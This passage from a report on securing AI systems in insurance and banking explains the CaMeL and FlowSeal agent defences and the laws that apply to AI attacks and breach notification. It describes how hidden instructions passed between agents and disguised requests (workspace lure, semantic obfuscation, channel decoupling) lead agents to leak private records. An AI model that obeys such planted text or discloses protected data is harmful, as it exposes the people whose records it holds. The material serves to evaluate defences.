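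CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the share they completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planner has to write its program before it sees any documents, so it can't easily adapt when one contains something unexpected. An insurer with a strong model would lose a good deal of useful work to stop attacks that rarely succeeded in the attack test. The argument for using CaMeL anyway is that its restriction on the planner applies whatever the attacker writes. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may not hold against attackers who adapt.

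The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the point where one agent hands work to another. In one demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a hidden instruction. The coordinator's planner never reads the records, but its program pastes the summary into a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole request, including the hidden instruction, as coming from its user, so it also emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

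Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending outside text through a separate data channel that the receiving planner can't read. No attack then succeeded, and the agents' task completion rate was about three points lower than with ordinary CaMeL. However, the researchers ran all these tests without any rules about tags, so the results measure how well CaMeL protects the plan, not how well it would stop the settlement letter from going to the wrong address. To prevent that, the insurer has to write suitable rules and keep them up to date.

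### FlowSeal

An outsider may be able to get a record from an agent with an ordinary-looking request instead of a hidden command. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026), Shim, Karim and colleagues tested three ways of making such requests. In their running example, a woman's agent holds a man's psychiatric diagnosis, and his former wife wants it.

- **Workspace lure.** She shares a page about his case and asks the agent to fill in its section.
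- **Semantic obfuscation.** She lists true and false facts about him and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The facts that remain are true.
- **Channel decoupling.** She emails the agent to ask for a one-word reply, while a shared page asks it to write down the details.

The best-known defence of this kind is a prompt that tells the agent to get the owner's consent before it answers a request for information. The three attacks get around such a prompt because the agent doesn't recognise them as requests for information.

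The researchers' defence, FlowSeal, makes the check in a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Each sensitive record has a label naming its owner. The program tracks which records the agent may have used and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows messages to trusted recipients and stops messages to blocked ones. For any other recipient, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so the attacker's cover story has no direct effect on it.

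The table shows the percentage of sensitive items that leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times. The middle column is for a prompt that sets out a strict consent procedure.

| Attack | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace lure | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Semantic obfuscation | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Channel decoupling | 43.8 | 2.2 |

In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts containing invented data, semantic obfuscation extracted 34.7% of the items from an agent whose privacy checker could only give advice, and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

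FlowSeal is cheap to run. A run with FlowSeal cost $0.109 on average, compared with $0.092 with no defence, so 10,000 runs would cost about $170 more. Runs also took 37% longer, mainly because the agent rewrites and resends messages that FlowSeal blocks.

FlowSeal's larger drawback is that it also withholds records it should release. When the request was legitimate and the owner would have consented if asked, agents with FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agents asking for consent less often, 0.71 times per run instead of about once. This can explain only part of the difference, because the rate would still have been only about 47% if each request had led to disclosure as often as it did with the consent prompt. For an insurer, this could mean that a doctor who has the patient's permission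 often doesn't get a report. FlowSeal's 72.4% success rate on ordinary tasks doesn't reflect this problem, because those tasks didn't involve sensitive records.

The checker is also a weak point because, as a language model, it can make mistakes. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, only 1.3% of items leaked in the workspace lure, but the agents completed none of the ordinary tasks. When they allowed every such message, 24.9% leaked. The labels alone therefore can't distinguish harmless messages from harmful ones. The checker sometimes misses paraphrases, and an attacker might split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. In one failure, the agent disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered as sensitive.

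FlowSeal and CaMeL address different threats. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their study, partly because OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against it far less often than an earlier model. That may be too optimistic, given Gray Swan's estimate for the same model in the previous section. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If the former wife is the agent's user, the planner will treat her request to fill in a page as a legitimate task, and only a rule about who may read the diagnosis could stop the agent from disclosing it.

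In the garage example, CaMeL's planner wouldn't add a search for injury claims, because it never reads the invoice. FlowSeal might miss the theft, because its published algorithm checks tools that write or share before they run, but examines the output of tools that read only after they run. If the insurer classes the price lookup as reading, the agent will have sent the records out in the web address before FlowSeal checks anything. To prevent this, the insurer would have to treat every web request and search query as an outbound message.

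## Legal duties to secure an assessment and report a breach

Suppose a US bank with $40 billion in assets also lends in Ireland through a subsidiary. In December 2026, an intruder steals a broker's password and copies the loan applications of 3,000 people in Ireland and 1,000 in the US. The intruder also uses the broker's connection to copy the scoring model and test whether certain people were in its training data. Accomplices then take out seven loans by inventing years of employment, using the copied model as a guide.

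The law covers the copied applications in detail but is much less clear about the rest, because breach rules protect data and seldom mention decisions.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act names specific attacks on AI models. Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds membership inference to the list. Whoever develops the system must meet these requirements, including a bank that builds its own model.

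Systems that keep learning while in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. This requirement could apply when a lender wrongly stops lending to a group, which is the self-sustaining error described in the section on poisoning.

The article is harder to apply to a dishonest applicant. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The intruder is clearly unauthorised, but the bank invited the accomplices to fill in its form. A bank could argue that the duty doesn't cover them, but this may well fail because the same paragraph mentions adversarial inputs without limiting who sends them.

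The Act also doesn't set a level of protection. The law firm Lewis Silkin observed that it does little to explain the attacks it names. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, finds shortcomings in Article 15 and aims to inform the standards and measurement methods that should address them. The paragraph that requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks covers accuracy and robustness but doesn't mention cybersecurity. In one experiment described earlier, adversarial training raised the share of defaults that a network caught under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%, but Article 15 doesn't specify whether that is enough.

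### Which assessments are high-risk, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and part of it appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The table combines that list with examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Detecting financial fraud; monitoring loans already made |
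| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health cover | Managing health insurance claims |
| Public benefits | Deciding who is eligible; flagging applications for possible fraud | Choosing which office handles an application |
| Emergencies | Ranking calls or patients by urgency | Transcribing calls |

A welfare agency's fraud model therefore counts as high-risk and a bank's doesn't, although criminals probably attack the bank's more often. The Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that the draft exempts a credit system if its main purpose is fraud detection, but doesn't extend this exemption to life and health insurers. Car insurance isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

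A tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits caseworker is also exempt from the high-risk rules if the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Hidden text in a report can change the summary, so the exemption is safe only if caseworkers actually read the originals.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which became law on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

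Article 15 therefore doesn't yet bind the bank in this example. Even after December 2027, it won't apply to a model already in use by then until the design changes significantly. Monthly retraining on new outcomes may not count as such a change, and a bank might put off redesigning a weak model to avoid the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

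### Security rules that already apply

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires security that matches the risk to people's data. If personal data can leak through a scoring interface, this duty covers the interface as well as the database. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text for data protection officers, warns that adversarial training, input checks and query limits are often not enough to protect models from attack. It concludes that an organisation that cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level may have to give up using AI for that purpose.

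EU banks and insurers must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires them to manage the risks of their computer systems, test the systems and control their technology suppliers. DORA protects all of a bank's data, including data that isn't about people, so it also covers the scoring model.

"Appropriate" security is easier to judge when the failure is ordinary. In October 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack in which hackers stole data on 6.6 million people. Capita's systems raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer. The case fell under the UK's version of the GDPR and didn't involve an attack on an AI model, but a bank that ignored an alert about thousands of scoring queries for two days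 could expect similar criticism.

US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 model risk guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It advises them to validate models before use, compare predictions with outcomes, keep an inventory of models and check those bought from vendors. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

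The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, so it doesn't cover a language model that reads payslips. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The bulletin said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

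The guidance attributes declining model performance to causes such as new products, clients or market conditions, and doesn't mention deliberate attacks. It suggests that a bank consider recalibrating a model when results deviate from expectations. Recalibrating is sensible when the economy changes, but if the unexpected defaults come from seven fraudulent loans, it builds the fraud into the model. The bank should find out who the defaulters are before it retrains the model.

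### Who the bank must tell

At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the bank sees an alert about the broker's account. By 3 p.m. it is reasonably certain that someone copied the applications, which makes it "aware" of a breach under the GDPR. It has 72 hours to notify Ireland's Data Protection Commission, so the deadline is 3 p.m. on Friday. It can send missing details later, but it must give reasons if it notifies the Commission late.

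| Whom the bank tells | Rule | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish financial supervisor | DORA | A major incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness |
| Irish data protection authority | GDPR | A breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible |
| Borrowers in Ireland | GDPR | A high risk to them | Without undue delay |
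| US bank supervisor | Federal incident rule | Material disruption, actual or reasonably likely | 36 hours after the bank determines this |
| Borrowers in the US | Federal guidance on customer notice | Misuse of sensitive data that has happened or is reasonably possible | As soon as possible |

The stolen applications contain bank account numbers and copies of identity documents, so the risk to the borrowers is probably high and the bank has to tell them. The GDPR waives this notice if encryption made the data unreadable to the intruder, but that exemption doesn't apply here because the intruder used a valid login.

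The theft may not trigger the 36-hour rule in the US, since copying 1,000 applications doesn't stop a bank from lending. But under the federal guidance on customer notice, the bank should still tell its supervisor as soon as possible about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information. State laws add their own deadlines. A lender that isn't a bank falls under the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule instead, and has 30 days from discovery to report the theft of unencrypted information about 500 or more consumers.

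Another part of the Commission's November 2025 package would extend the European deadline to 96 hours and require notice to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

### When the attacker takes no records

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. This definition fits the theft of a file better than the inference of personal data from a model's answers.

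The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for each person in the training set, the likelihood that anyone could extract their personal data, either directly or through queries, is "insignificant". This test covers all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

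That last condition is demanding because an attack with low average accuracy can still identify one person, like the surgeon in the section on what a model's answers reveal. A bank that reports only an attack's average accuracy therefore hasn't shown that its model is anonymous.

The opinion suggests that a regulator can instead ask for evidence such as tests against membership inference and reconstruction, and records of who ran them and how. It also mentions the ratio of training data to parameters, which is high for the toy model but may be low for a large neural network. The EDPB cautions that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documents don't show that the bank took effective measures, the regulator can find that the bank failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

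#### Membership inference

If the training data came only from overdue accounts, a successful test reveals that a named person was once in collections. That fact is personal data even though the intruder inferred it. Since the intruder also used a stolen password, the bank should treat the incident as a breach.

The answer is less certain if the broker runs the same test with its own login. The safer course is to treat the disclosure as unauthorised, because the bank gave the broker access to score applicants, not to investigate former borrowers. The bank could argue that its security worked as intended because the broker had permission to send queries, but then a bank with no query limits would have fewer breaches to report than one with strict limits, which can't be the purpose of the rule.

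The opinion covers probabilistic extraction but sets no threshold for how confident the attacker has to be. In the earlier examples, one answer raised the chance that an applicant was in the data from 1% to 3.2%, while the surgeon's answer was close to proof. A bank would have good reason to notify the regulator about the surgeon. It might decide that the other case poses no real risk, but if it considers the case a breach, the GDPR still requires it to keep an internal record.

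#### A copied model

If someone stole the toy model, the bank would lose a trade secret, but the thief would learn almost nothing about any borrower, so the theft probably wouldn't be a personal data breach. The theft of a random forest could be one, because the record counts in its file can let someone rebuild the training data. The bank therefore has to find out whether the intruder took the file or only trained a substitute on the model's outputs. The opinion requires regulators to consider direct access to a model, even if the owner never meant to release it.

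The same model might also be anonymous for one person and not for another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft, open for consultation until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026). Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it and what they can realistically do with it. By this reasoning, a forest could be anonymous for a broker who sees only decisions but not for a thief who has the file and some of the borrowers' records. A bank that assessed its model before the theft would therefore have to assess it again.

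DORA may require a report even if the copy contains no personal data, because the incident compromised confidential data. The incident must be serious enough to count as major.

#### A false application

The accomplices wrote false job histories on their own applications. This is fraud but not a personal data breach, because they saw nobody else's data and altered no record the bank already held. If the intruder had changed an honest borrower's job history in the database, that would have been a breach, since the GDPR's definition includes unauthorised alteration.

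The US 36-hour rule covers harm to the integrity of information as well as its secrecy. A large evasion campaign that forced the bank to suspend lending could therefore qualify, but an attack that affected only seven loans would not. None of these notification rules clearly requires the bank to tell applicants who are later harmed by the fraud.

### Correcting the decisions

Cancelling the broker's password stops the intruder from sending more queries, but the intruder still has the copied model. Accomplices can keep using the copy to plan false applications until the bank changes its own model or starts confirming applicants' employment.

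Before it repairs anything, the bank should preserve the query log, the model file, the training data and the cutoff in use at the time. The bank can use the log to identify whose records the intruder tested, and therefore whom it may have to notify. Without the log, it might have to treat everyone in the training data as exposed. The log also contains personal data, so few employees should have access to it.

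The bank should keep this evidence for more than six months. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers and users of a high-risk system must generally keep its logs for at least that long. Here, the accomplices borrow in December and count as defaulters in April. The bank retrains its model in May and finds the fraud in August, eight months after the queries. If it had deleted the logs after six months, it could no longer connect the loans with the copied model.

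Suppose the seven loans all fell into the bracket described in the section on poisoning, which seven unpaid loans were enough to close. The model that the bank retrained in May then refuses everyone in the bracket, 40 people by August. When the bank removes the seven loans and retrains the model, the bracket's default rate drops back below the cutoff.

Correcting the model helps only future applicants, so the bank also has to find the 40. It can do this if it recorded which version of the model scored each application. It should rescore them with the corrected model and offer those who pass a new decision based on up-to-date information, because their finances may have changed. It should also check other approvals that came through the broker's connection, starting with those that depended on unconfirmed years of employment.

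Under the GDPR, people can contest a significant decision that a bank made solely by automated means and ask for a human to review it. The reviewer needs to know about the incident, or they may confirm the corrupted score. An applicant can also use the right to reasons, discussed in the section on copying models, but an explanation of the score won't necessarily include the fraudulent loans behind it.

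The 40 applicants are unlikely to contest the bank's decisions unless the bank contacts them. The breach notices went to the people whose applications the intruder copied, and the 40 applied months later. Those in the US got a refusal letter, perhaps giving their debts or length of employment as the reason. The letter accurately describes how the model scored them, so they have no reason to suspect that seven strangers' unpaid loans changed the result.
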